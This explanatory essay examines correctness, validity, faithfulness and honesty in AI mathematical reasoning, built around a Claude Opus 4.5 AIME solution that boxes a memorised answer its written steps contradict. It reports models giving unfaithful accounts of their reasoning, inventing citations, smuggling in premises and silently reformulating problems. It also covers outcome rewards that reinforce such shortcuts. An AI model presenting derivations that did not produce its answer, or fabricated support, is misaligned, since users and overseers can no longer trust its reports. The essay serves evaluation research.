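# Correctness, validity, faithfulness and honesty in AI mathematical reasoning

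## Four questions about one solution

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Given a mathematical problem, current models usually write out steps and then state a result. The solution is correct if the result is true, valid if the steps prove it, faithful if the model reached it by those steps, and honest if the model takes what it writes to be true. Anyone with an answer key can check whether the solution is correct, but the key doesn't show whether it has the other three properties.

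Which question matters most depends on how someone will use the solution. A mathematician who wants to build on a model's theorem needs a proof that holds, but may not care how the model found it. A safety researcher who reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour needs the text to match what the model did, even when the mathematics is uninteresting.

One short solution to a school competition problem raises all of these questions. The problem comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. It is Problem 7 of the second 2025 paper (AoPS Wiki, *2025 AIME II Problems/Problem 7*). A is the set of positive divisors of 2025, and B is a randomly chosen subset of A. The probability that B is nonempty and that the least common multiple of its elements is 2025 equals m/n in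 lowest terms. The task is to find m + n.

### The correct solution

Since 2025 = 3⁴ · 5², every divisor has the form 3ᵃ · 5ᵇ, with a between 0 and 4 and b between 0 and 2. That makes 5 · 3 = 15 divisors and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets, all equally likely. The least common multiple of a set of numbers contains the highest power of each prime that occurs among them, so it equals 2025 exactly when the subset contains a multiple of 3⁴ = 81 and a multiple of 5² = 25, which can be the same number.

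The subsets that fail are easier to count. Twelve divisors (4 · 3) lack the factor 3⁴, so 2¹² = 4,096 subsets contain no multiple of 81. Ten divisors (5 · 2) lack 5², so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets contain no multiple of 25. Eight divisors (4 · 2) lack both factors, and the 2⁸ = 256 subsets made only of these appear in both counts. Subtracting the two counts removes those 256 subsets twice, so they go back in once:

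32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904

Since 27,904 = 2⁸ · 109, the probability 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, and m + n = 237. A second solution on the AoPS Wiki confirms the count. If B contains 2025, the other 14 divisors are free, which gives 2¹⁴ subsets. If B lacks 2025 but contains 405, it must also contain at least one of the four remaining multiples of 25 (15 ways), and the other nine divisors are free. If B lacks both 2025 and 405, it must contain 81 and at least one of the same four multiples of 25 (15 ways), and the other eight divisors are free. The total is 16,384 + 7,680 + 3,840 = 27,904.

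### What Claude Opus 4.5 wrote

The company Anthropic develops the Claude models and publishes a long account of each one's abilities and safety tests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, its researchers reproduce the model's answer to this problem. The model first wrote one line of private reasoning, which contained the factorisation of 2025 and nothing else. The rest stood in the reply to the user:

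| Line of the reply | Check |
|---|---|
| 2025 = 3⁴ · 5², so 15 divisors and 2¹⁵ subsets | True |
| The subset needs a divisor with 3⁴ and one with 5² | True |
| 2¹⁰ subsets lack 3⁴ and 2¹² lack 5² | False: it is the other way round |
| 2⁸ subsets lack both | True |
| 2¹⁵ − 2¹⁰ − 2¹² + 2⁸ = 27,904 | True |
| Subtracting the empty set leaves 27,903 | False: the 27,904 do not include the empty set |
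| The probability is 27,903/32,768, in lowest terms | Wrong probability, though the fraction is in lowest terms |
| 27,903 + 32,768 = 237 | False: the sum is 60,671 |

The swap in the third line does no harm, because the calculation subtracts both numbers anyway, but subtracting the empty set is a mistake. The worked solution *2025 AIME II Problema 7* notes that a subset containing a multiple of 81 and a multiple of 25 is automatically nonempty. The empty set is counted once among all subsets, subtracted once with each of the two failing groups, and added back once with the overlap, so its net count is already zero. Subtracting it again makes the model's count one too low and removes the common factor of 256 that reduces the correct fraction to 109/128.

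From there the written steps lead to 60,671, which is too large to be an AIME answer. Neither 109 nor 128 appears in the text. The model still boxed the correct answer, 237.

### Where the 237 came from

Anthropic's explanation is that the model had memorized the answer. Its researchers write that the model "suddenly writes down the correct answer despite not reasoning toward it". Claude Opus 4.5 was trained on public internet text up to May 2025, about three months after the competition, and Anthropic had tried to remove test questions from that text with three filters. One dropped documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. Another dropped documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token runs with a test (tokens are words or pieces of words). A third looked for marker strings that some test authors insert so that developers can exclude their files. A web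 page that rewords a single question can get past all three, and Anthropic found that the training text still contained reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers that models had generated.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.77% on the 2025 AIME without tools and 100% with Python, but Anthropic warns that leaked material may have inflated the score. It repeated the warning in February 2026 for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 99.79%.

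The evidence that the model remembered the answer is good but circumstantial. Anthropic does not say whether Problem 7 was among the leftovers. Luck is a poor explanation, since a blind guess at an AIME answer succeeds once in a thousand tries, and no ordinary slip in addition turns two five-digit numbers into the right three-digit one. Silent calculation is more plausible. A model that had got as far as 27,904 might have reduced the correct fraction without writing it down, and so have had 237 before the mistaken subtraction.

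Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call a jump of this kind, in which a correct expression appears without a derivation, a "miracle step". They had another model, the small Qwen3-4B, answer competition problems without writing any steps, after training that had rewarded only its final answers. The right answer was among the model's 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. Sixty-four random integers between 0 and 999 would include it about 6% of the time. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems it had got right through other kinds of faulty reasoning.

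Easy problems do not explain this, because the model solved fewer than one in five problems on the harder sets in a single attempt, even when it could write out its steps. Mang and colleagues therefore regard memorisation as a likely contributor. Their probe shows only that the model often had access to the answer without the written steps. It could have remembered the answer, estimated it from the type of problem, or done part of the work without writing it down.

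### The parts of a model's output

People use the word "reasoning" for several different things, which are distinct in the 237 case. The final answer is the number, expression or verdict that a model gives as its result. The trace, also called a chain of thought, is the reasoning text that a model writes before its reply. In this case, it is the single line with the factorisation. The derivation is the sequence of mathematical steps offered in support of the final answer, wherever they appear. Claude Opus 4.5 put almost all of its derivation in the reply, while other models put most of theirs in the trace and send the user a summary.

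Some developers use the output format to separate a model's reasoning from its final answer. The training prompt in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) requires the reasoning in one pair of tags and the final answer, with no explanation, in another. A program can then extract the answer and ignore the rest.

Unlike the rest, which is text, the internal computation consists of the numerical operations inside the network that produce each piece of text. A language model writes one token at a time. The network turns all the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This procedure does not guarantee that the token after an equals sign is the sum of the numbers before it. When Claude Opus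 4.5 had written "27903 + 32768 =", the problem statement was still part of its input, so an association between that problem and the number 237 could outweigh the addition.

Training can strengthen such associations. After a model has learned from general text, developers often train it further on problems with known answers, using an outcome reward, a training signal computed from the final answer alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a prominent example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. It did not use a second network to judge the steps, partly because the model might have learned to exploit the judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how a model can learn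 from such a coarse signal. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and the training program marks each one right or wrong and compares it with the rest of the group. The program then adjusts the network to make the text of the better solutions more probable.

Under a pure outcome reward, the 237 solution would earn full marks, and the adjustment would make the model more likely to produce its text, including the false addition. Mang and colleagues make the same point about miracle steps in general, arguing that a reward reinforces shortcuts if it treats them the same as real derivations.

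Anthropic saw something similar to the AIME answer while training Claude Opus 4.5. It used another Claude model to summarise and rate several hundred thousand training transcripts, and found "unfaithful or deceptive" reasoning of this kind on roughly 1% of the training questions in science, engineering and mathematics. Typically the model settled on one answer in its trace and then gave a different one. Anthropic thinks the model most likely recognised the problem and gave the correct answer even though its reasoning had led to another. The 1% probably understates how often the model answers from recall, because a model that recalls a result and then writes tidy steps towards it shows no mismatch between its reasoning and its answer.

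### Scoring the solution

Correctness means that the final answer is mathematically true for the question asked. The answer here, 237, is correct.

A derivation is valid when every step follows from its premises, earlier steps and accepted results. The solution fails this test first at the swapped counts, which a lenient examiner might forgive, then at the empty set, and finally at the last addition, which cannot be justified. Swapping the two counts back, deleting the subtraction of 1 and reducing the fraction would turn the argument into the standard proof. A reader who skims the reply sees the right method, plausible numbers and the right result, and could easily miss that the last line is absurd.

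A derivation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Readers usually cannot judge this from the text alone, but here they can see that adding 27,903 and 32,768 did not produce 237. The earlier lines may well record calculations that the model performed, since 27,904 is a correct total, but those calculations did not produce the boxed answer. Anthropic also calls the answer "unfaithful", but explains the word as expressing untrue information in the chain of thought, which is closer to a failure of validity. A true and valid derivation can also be unfaithful if the model got its answer from somewhere else.

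Finding out where an answer actually came from requires looking inside the network. Anthropic did this in a related case from the training of Claude Opus 4.6. The problem asked for the area of a triangle, and the correct answer was 24. The training data listed 48 by mistake, so the model had been rewarded for answering 48. In its trace, the model repeatedly calculated 24 but kept writing 48, along with complaints about doing so, and it gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic's researchers then traced the output back through the network's internal features, which are patterns of activity that they can associate with a meaning. They found that a feature promoting the output "48" was active while the model was still reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. This is direct evidence that a memorised answer overrode the calculation. By contrast, Anthropic's argument about the 237 transcript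 is based on the text and on what it found in the training data.

Honesty means that the model asserts only what it takes to be true, with no more confidence than it has. Nobody can score the solution's honesty from the text alone, because that requires comparing what the model asserted with what it believed. In its constitution for Claude, the document that describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic writes that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". Whether the AIME answer breaks that rule depends on what the model took to be true when it wrote the last line.

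At least three explanations fit the words equally well. The model may have represented the sum as 60,671 but written 237 because it expected a grader to accept that answer. That would be a lie. Or it may have written 237 without computing the sum, because it associated that number with the problem. The equation would then be false but not a lie, and the reply as a whole would be a confabulation, a false account of one's own reasoning given without knowing that it is false. Or the model may have made an ordinary mistake about the sum and believed that both the equation and the answer were true.

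The reply also contains more than one assertion. "The answer is 237" is true, and the model quite possibly took it to be true. "27,903 + 32,768 = 237" is false. The ordered steps also imply that the model used them to find the answer, which is false as well. A model could be honest about the first of these and dishonest about the others. In the triangle case, the model at least objects in its trace that the answer is really 24, which is some sign of a conflict between what it had worked out and what it wrote. In the AIME reply, the model goes from the false sum to the boxed answer without comment, and the transcript contains no evidence of what the network represented when it wrote the equals sign.

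## Correctness: whether the final answer is true

An answer key is a convenient way to check whether a final answer is true for the question asked, but matching the key is not the same as being true.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, found an incomplete answer key in Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 9 · 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85 = 5 · 17. OpenAI's model GPT-5 gave the complete solution, all pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). A second model, instructed to trust the key, marked this answer wrong.

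The question can also be faulty. Another Omni-MATH problem asks for the perimeter of a figure that the dataset does not include. The answer key gives 23, but GPT-5 replied that it needed to see the figure, which was the right response to the text it was given. GPT-5 objected to the missing image in 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with one, and the same grader marked all 28 replies wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reproduces a school problem in which a grasshopper jumps 13 inches, "2 inches farther than the grasshopper", and the student must say how far the frog jumped. The key's answer, 11, is surely what the problem's author meant, but it doesn't follow from the problem as written.

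### How a program checks an answer

To check an answer, a grader first has to find it in the model's reply. The prompt usually tells the model to put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that a program can search for. Some graders just take the last number in the reply. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) links this practice to wrongly rejected answers on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems.

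Next, the program normalises the answer and the reference by removing spaces and standardising symbols. If the two strings match, it accepts the answer. This step has to handle many trivial differences. *TinyV* (2025) lists some that can make a rule-based checker reject a correct answer, such as "f(x) = 2 x" against "f(x)=2x", or +∞ against ∞.

If the strings differ, the program can compare the answers numerically or algebraically. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives the example of 1 − √2 and −√2 + 1, which are the same number written as different strings. A symbolic algebra library such as SymPy converts both strings to expressions and subtracts one from the other. The difference simplifies to zero, so the answers are equal.

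Hand-written rules cannot cover every case. For example, they may not recognise that 3 hours is 180 minutes (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *From Accuracy to Robustness*). Many graders therefore pass the remaining cases to a language model judge. Judging these cases can be hard. For one Omni-MATH problem, the answer key gives the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, while GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal for every n, but showing this takes a proof. Omni-Judge, a small model built to grade this collection, rejected the answer because the key contained no rounding. The stronger GPT-5 mini worked through the algebra and accepted it.

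*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, used by the evaluation platform MathArena. If MathArena's SymPy-based program cannot read an answer, the platform asks the model being tested to restate it. A model judge also grades the answers, and people review every case where the judge and the program disagree, which is fewer than 1% of answers.

### How often the check is wrong

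Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on a strong model's answers to problems from four training sets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and about 22% on the most challenging set. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved problems with more complicated answers. The study judged correctness by GPT-4o's verdicts, which closely matched those of human graders on a sample of 1,000.

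In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave four checkers reference answers rewritten in ways that cannot change their meaning, so no human or model had to decide whether a checker was right. The best checker accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers and the worst 53.8%. Spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures of one common checker. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures do not translate directly into lost benchmark points.

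Xin also found a checker that predictably accepts some false answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. It rejected all off-by-one answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards. It would accept 27,903 in place of 27,904, the count that Claude Opus 4.5 got wrong in the AIME problem.

Model judges can accept many wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based checker with a model judge on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. One of the 52 was 0.028672, which exactly equals the answer key's 448/15,625. The judge wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168, including a reply to 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …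 + 99 − 100 that miscopied the sum and then produced empty boxes.

A judge may accept a response that doesn't even look like an answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled a Llama-3-70B judge 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. They also cite a model that erred more in the other direction, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

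The choice of judge can change which model ranks first. Ballon and colleagues had Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini grade five models on 4,181 cleaned problems, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked first only under GPT-5 mini's grading. The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the cases where the problem and answer key were sound. Because that rate applies only to disputed answers, it suggests that Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake. Disputes were most common on the hardest problems, which are the ones meant to separate strong models.

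### Errors in the answer key

Even a perfect comparison with the answer key can't show whether an answer is true if the key is wrong. In one problem from the school benchmark SVAMP, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more. The problem asks how many he brought, and the key gives 9 instead of 6. Some GSM8K keys treat percentage growth as linear, as if two years at 10% came to 20% instead of 21%. *ASyMOB* (2025) points out a typing error in the benchmark OlympiadBench, where a stray comma turned the answer ½√x into "½, √x", so a mechanical checker cannot match the right answer to the key.

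*KisMATH* (2025) reports that among 1,000 randomly chosen GSM8K test problems, 11 had wrong answer keys and 9 were ambiguous. The check started from problems where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the key, so it would have missed any error that o3 shared, and the combined rate of 2% is best read as a minimum. *ASyMOB* cites rates of up to 5–10% for labelling and formatting errors in existing mathematical benchmarks.

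Harder benchmarks can contain more errors, probably because fewer people can check them. FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, released a new version in June 2026 to fix errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Not all of the errors were wrong answer keys, but older FrontierMath scores still come from a substantially faulty test.

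Errors in the answer key matter most when models are good. A 2% error rate in the key hardly changes the score of a model that gets half the problems wrong, but when a model gets 97% right, many of its remaining "mistakes" may be errors in the key. During training, a wrong key also rewards a false answer, as in the triangle problem where Claude Opus 4.6 learned to answer 48.

Conversely, a model can work out the right result and then report a different one. Yoshida and colleagues examined 583 MATH problems on which Llama-3.3-70B had apparently failed, after excluding answers equivalent to the key. In 15 cases, the model was right or the key was faulty. In 37, the model reached the right result but copied it out wrongly, so its final answer was still incorrect.

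### True answers without a solution

A model can also give a true answer without having solved the problem. The simplest way is to guess, and the format of the answer largely determines how well that works:

| Type of answer | Strategy | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One of five options, as in the Math Kangaroo contest | Pick at random | 20% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999, as in the AIME | Pick at random | 0.1% |
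| Last digit of the product of five random whole numbers | Pick a digit at random | 10% |
| Last digit of the product of five random whole numbers | Always answer 0 | 65% |

Random guessing would give, on average, about 34 correct answers on the 168 Kangaroo problems that MathArena uses, and 0.03 on the 30 AIME problems from one year.

The last two rows describe an invented test, but a computer-generated benchmark can easily have this flaw. A product ends in 0 if at least one factor is even and at least one is a multiple of 5. The chance that all five numbers are odd is 0.5⁵, the chance that none is a multiple of 5 is 0.8⁵, and the chance of both is 0.4⁵. Always answering 0 therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ − 0.8⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 65%. Having ten possible answers gives little protection against guessing if one of them is right most of the time. Anyone using such a test should find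 out what a constant answer scores before concluding that a model can multiply.

A model can also guess by working out a few small cases, finding a pattern and assuming that it continues. The answer is true whenever the pattern holds, even if the model has no reason to think it must.

A model can also give a correct answer by recalling it, which requires even less mathematics. One Omni-MATH entry asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at the November 2023 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Nobody can work that out without the question papers, yet GPT-5 answered correctly. Ballon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may have seen the contest material in training, though a lucky guess is hard to rule out for a single question of this kind.

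### Making answers hard to guess

FrontierMath's designers tried to make its problems "guessproof", as Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) put it in *Beyond benchmark scores*. The model has to submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. To make it harder for models to recall answers from training, Epoch AI keeps all but twelve problems private, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset. MathArena instead uses recent competitions and questions from new research papers.

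These precautions work better against blind guessing and recall than against heuristics. Ho and colleagues asked fourteen mathematicians to review 29 traces that o3-mini-high, an early-2025 OpenAI model, had written on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen traces ended in a correct answer. In one of these, the model formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. The reviewers found such shortcuts, which Ho and colleagues call "cheesing", in a substantial minority of the correct solutions. The sample is small and OpenAI supplied the traces, so it gives no reliable rate, but it shows that a model can use an unproved conjecture to reach the correct answer even when the format resists guessing.

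Later models solved harder problems and still used unexpected methods. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, judged two of GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The researcher who wrote a problem that remained unsolved suspected that models failed because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had needed to prove it when the question came up in his research, and the truth may be subtler than the assumption. On another problem, an unproved assumption could easily lead to the right answer, and a check of the final answer alone would then give full marks.

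### Problems with no final answer

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof of a conclusion already given in the problem statement. Omni-MATH has 115 such problems. One asks for a proof that a certain circle exists, and its answer key reads "Proven: such a circle S exists." GPT-5 wrote "True" and gave a proof. Omni-Judge compared "True" with the key, judged that the two differed in meaning, and marked the answer wrong. A more lenient judge would hardly be better, because a model could then get credit by writing only "True".

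MathArena leaves out some proof problems and turns others into questions with a definite answer, if that doesn't make them much easier. The drawback of this conversion shows in the problem about mn − 1, where a program can confirm with one division that (9, 2) belongs on the list but cannot confirm by trying pairs that the list is complete. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the same limit for open research problems, where a computer can often check that a proposed object has the required properties, but not a claim that no such object exists.

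When a model claims to have proved a statement, the claim is true only if the steps prove it, so someone or something has to check them. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert graders marked models' full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the best model scored 25%. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad, which MathArena graded with a panel of models and a human review of every solution. Reading proofs at this level takes a lot of work, so some newer benchmarks require them to be written in Lean, a formal language and proof assistant that checks each step mechanically.

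## Validity: whether each step follows

A derivation is valid if each step follows, and checking a proof means judging its validity. A valid derivation is also sound if it starts from the problem as posed and ends with the stated final answer.

A valid derivation can still fail to solve the problem. Suppose a student has to find the smallest prime number greater than 10 but misreads "prime" as "odd". The student argues that 10 is even, so the next whole number is odd, so the answer is 11. Every step follows, and 11 happens to be correct, but the argument shows only that 11 is the smallest odd number greater than 10. With 14 in place of 10, the same reasoning would have given 15 instead of 17.

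Soundness can also fail at the very end, as when Llama-3.3-70B reached the right result on some MATH problems and then miscopied it.

### Formal derivations and ordinary proofs

"Follows" has an exact meaning only inside a formal system, which fixes a language of symbols, a list of axioms and a list of inference rules. A formal derivation is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. One common rule allows B to be added once the derivation contains both A and "if A, then B". A program can check a derivation by comparing symbols, without any knowledge of the subject.

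Mathematicians rarely write proofs this way. An ordinary proof is prose mixed with formulas, and its author leaves out whatever the intended readers can supply. The AIME solution in the first section counts the divisors of 2025 by multiplying 5 by 3. This relies on a fact left out of the solution, that a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. A competition grader would not object, but a formal derivation would have to cite or prove that fact.

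Whether an omission is acceptable therefore depends on the reader. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) tests completeness by checking that every step rests on the problem, earlier steps or standard mathematical facts. This leaves open which facts are standard. A researcher can use the residue theorem (a tool for evaluating integrals) without comment, but a student in a first course may have to derive it.

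A gap also differs from an error, because a step with a gap may be true and easy to justify, while an erroneous step is false or does not follow. The two can look identical on the page, so a reader may have to try to justify the step to find out which it is.

### Does a correct proof have to be formalisable?

Many philosophers hold that an ordinary proof is correct if someone could turn it into a formal derivation. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, call this the Standard View. Its defenders differ over how close the proof must be to the derivation. Yacin Hamami requires that the translation be routine. Jeremy Avigad requires only that enough work would produce a formal derivation, even if that work includes filling gaps and correcting small errors. Jody Azzouni holds that an ordinary proof convinces mathematicians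 that a formal derivation exists, and that this explains why they agree so widely about which proofs are correct.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that being formalisable is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value, meaning fitness for the purposes proofs serve in mathematics.

Validity is not sufficient because a program could print correct derivations of trivial statements forever without teaching mathematicians anything they care about. Even a correct proof of an important theorem may not help anyone understand why the theorem holds. Weatherall and Wolfson quote the mathematician William Thurston on the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof reflected people's desire to understand it and had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

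Weatherall and Wolfson's argument against necessity is that no particular formal system is necessary. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gerhard Gentzen's proof that arithmetic is consistent therefore needs a principle from outside arithmetic, but logicians still value it. Weatherall and Wolfson do not think anyone could exhibit an accepted proof that no formal system can express. If one turned up, they expect that logicians would build a new system for it.

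Mathematicians also accept new results without formalising them, and according to Weatherall and Wolfson they almost never settle a dispute by formalising the proof. One exception is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. Its referees could not fully certify it, and Hales's team completed a formal proof in 2014.

Some failed proofs have done more for mathematics than most correct ones. Henri Poincaré wrongly claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (homology is an algebraic record of a space's holes) must be a sphere. His mistake led him to a counterexample and then to the Poincaré conjecture, which topologists worked on for a century.

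A defender of the Standard View can reply that all this is irrelevant, because the view is about whether a proof justifies its conclusion, and a dull proof can do that as well as an interesting one. Poincaré's argument inspired a great deal of work but gave nobody a good reason to believe its false conclusion. Avigad adds that the qualities mathematicians look for in a proof may help them recognise when a formal counterpart exists, so the two concerns support each other. John Burgess and Silvia De Toffoli think that many of the disagreements are just about terminology.

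Weatherall and Wolfson concede that an incorrect argument cannot justify anything by itself, but they hold that justification comes from the whole process of testing a claim, including the failed attempts. They also say that the Standard View gets the order of explanation backwards, because logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted. They argue that calling a proof wrong because it does not fit such a system would be like saying that Mercury made a mistake when its orbit departed from Newton's predictions.

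Both sides expect that if the steps of an accepted proof really follow, someone could write a formal version, and this agreement matters more for validity than their dispute does. Weatherall and Wolfson mainly argue about what else a proof needs to be worth having, which a model's proof can lack and still be valid.

### How proofs fail

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, whose answers they had not yet made public. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, describe how Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro did on them and include comments from each question's author. Joe Kileel judged the best answer to his question essentially correct, and Tammy Kolda thought the best answer to hers improved on her own answer. Most of the other attempts failed, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models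 on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the failures into four types.

One type of invalid step is the invented citation. Andrew Blumberg asked for a theorem in algebraic topology with a proof. Several attempts cited nonexistent lemmas from a paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and one credited the result to an invented paper. The claim behind a false citation may still be true, but the proof gives no reason to believe it.

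Checking that a source exists does not rule out this kind of problem. In answering Martin Hairer's question, GPT-5.2 Pro cited a real note from Hairer's homepage and wrote that it contained a detailed proof, but the note has only a very short sketch.

A smuggled premise is a substantial claim that a model presents as background knowledge, without proof or citation. One example involves the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields that comes from quantum field theory in three dimensions. Hairer asked whether shifting every field by the same smooth function gives a distribution with the same events of probability zero, and the answer is no. Some attempts relied on the assumption that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent in this sense to a simpler distribution, the Gaussian free field. The rest of the argument was valid and led to the answer yes, but the assumption is true only in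 two dimensions, not three.

Silent reformulation means solving an easier problem and presenting the result as a solution to the original. Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, whose long-run distribution matches a certain formula. She ruled out chains that use the polynomials in the formula to define their moves. The models used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that builds a chain for any target formula by using that formula to define the moves. The construction is mathematically correct, but it does not answer Williams's question because it relies on the polynomials she ruled out.

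Some attempts at Paul Nelson's question changed the problem more subtly. He asked for one function that would work in every case, but these attempts constructed a different function for each case. Some of them included a note that they had solved a weaker problem.

In the remaining type, each step works locally but the steps do not fit together. Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether certain surfaces with flat faces in four-dimensional space can always be smoothed without losing a geometric property. The two best attempts correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner. One then made changes near the corners that altered the surface along the edges, so the next step no longer applied there. The other assumed that the regions around the edges could be kept apart from those around the corners, although the edges run into the corners. Abouzaid thought both proofs could be repaired with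 a lot of calculation.

Reformulation is a failure of soundness in the terms used here, because every step may follow even though the argument starts from the wrong problem. The other three types are failures of validity. The list is incomplete, since a model can also state a false lemma. Shmuel Weinberger found a false lemma about fixed points, the points a map leaves where they are. He refuted it with a map that slides a whole line along itself and so has no fixed points.

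Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also looked for invented citations and smuggled premises in new proofs, but they examined only eight. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, wrote all of them, on three of the ten questions, and a single reader checked them. Each contained at least one important unsupported claim. One proof introduced the false assumption about the Φ⁴₃ measure as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". No citation was confirmed as invented, but 6 of the 22 references remained unresolved.

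The three questions were chosen because invented citations or premises slipped in without proof had already appeared in answers to them, so finding the problem in all eight proofs does not show how common it is. An automatic search for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", followed by a model's verdict on each, caught the problem in four of the eight. The other four contained no such phrases. Most of them applied a real theorem or a known result where it does not hold, which a reader can catch only by comparing the theorem's conditions with the problem.

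### Expert referees

Even specialists can take a while to find the flaw in a fluent proof. OpenAI writes in *first proof submissions* that it initially thought its attempt at Nelson's question was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary came out and other people analysed the proof.

For its next set of ten questions, in June 2026, the First Proof project copied journal peer review. It recruited about 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions by four AI systems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). At least two referees read each solution, without knowing which system had written it, and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection.

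Referees classed a revision as minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error and that nobody would need to review the fix, and as major otherwise. The classification therefore depended on whether a competent reader could fill a gap, rather than on the gap's size. By this standard, at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

The referees repeatedly found that systems worked out routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". This is better evidence that systems introduce premises without proving them than the audit of eight proofs, because it comes from many specialists reviewing stronger systems.

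For a third set of questions in October 2026, referees used a new marking scheme that scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1. A blank scored zero, and a wrong proof could score below zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this makes the effort of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. A proof counted as correct from 0.5 upwards, so "correct" includes proofs with minor errors that are easy to fix.

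GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems by this standard. ProofCouncil, a system that combines GPT-6 Astra with other models, solved nine. First Proof (2026) also reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so some proofs were judged correct despite inadequate citations. The problems and the marking scheme changed between June and October, so comparing the two sets of results is not a reliable measure of progress.

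### Models as graders

Thirty specialists cannot grade the thousands of proofs that a large benchmark or a training run produces, so developers often use models as graders. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reproduces typical instructions for a model grader. The grader receives the problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme with checkpoints and the proof to be marked. It must explain its assessment and give a score from 0 to 7.

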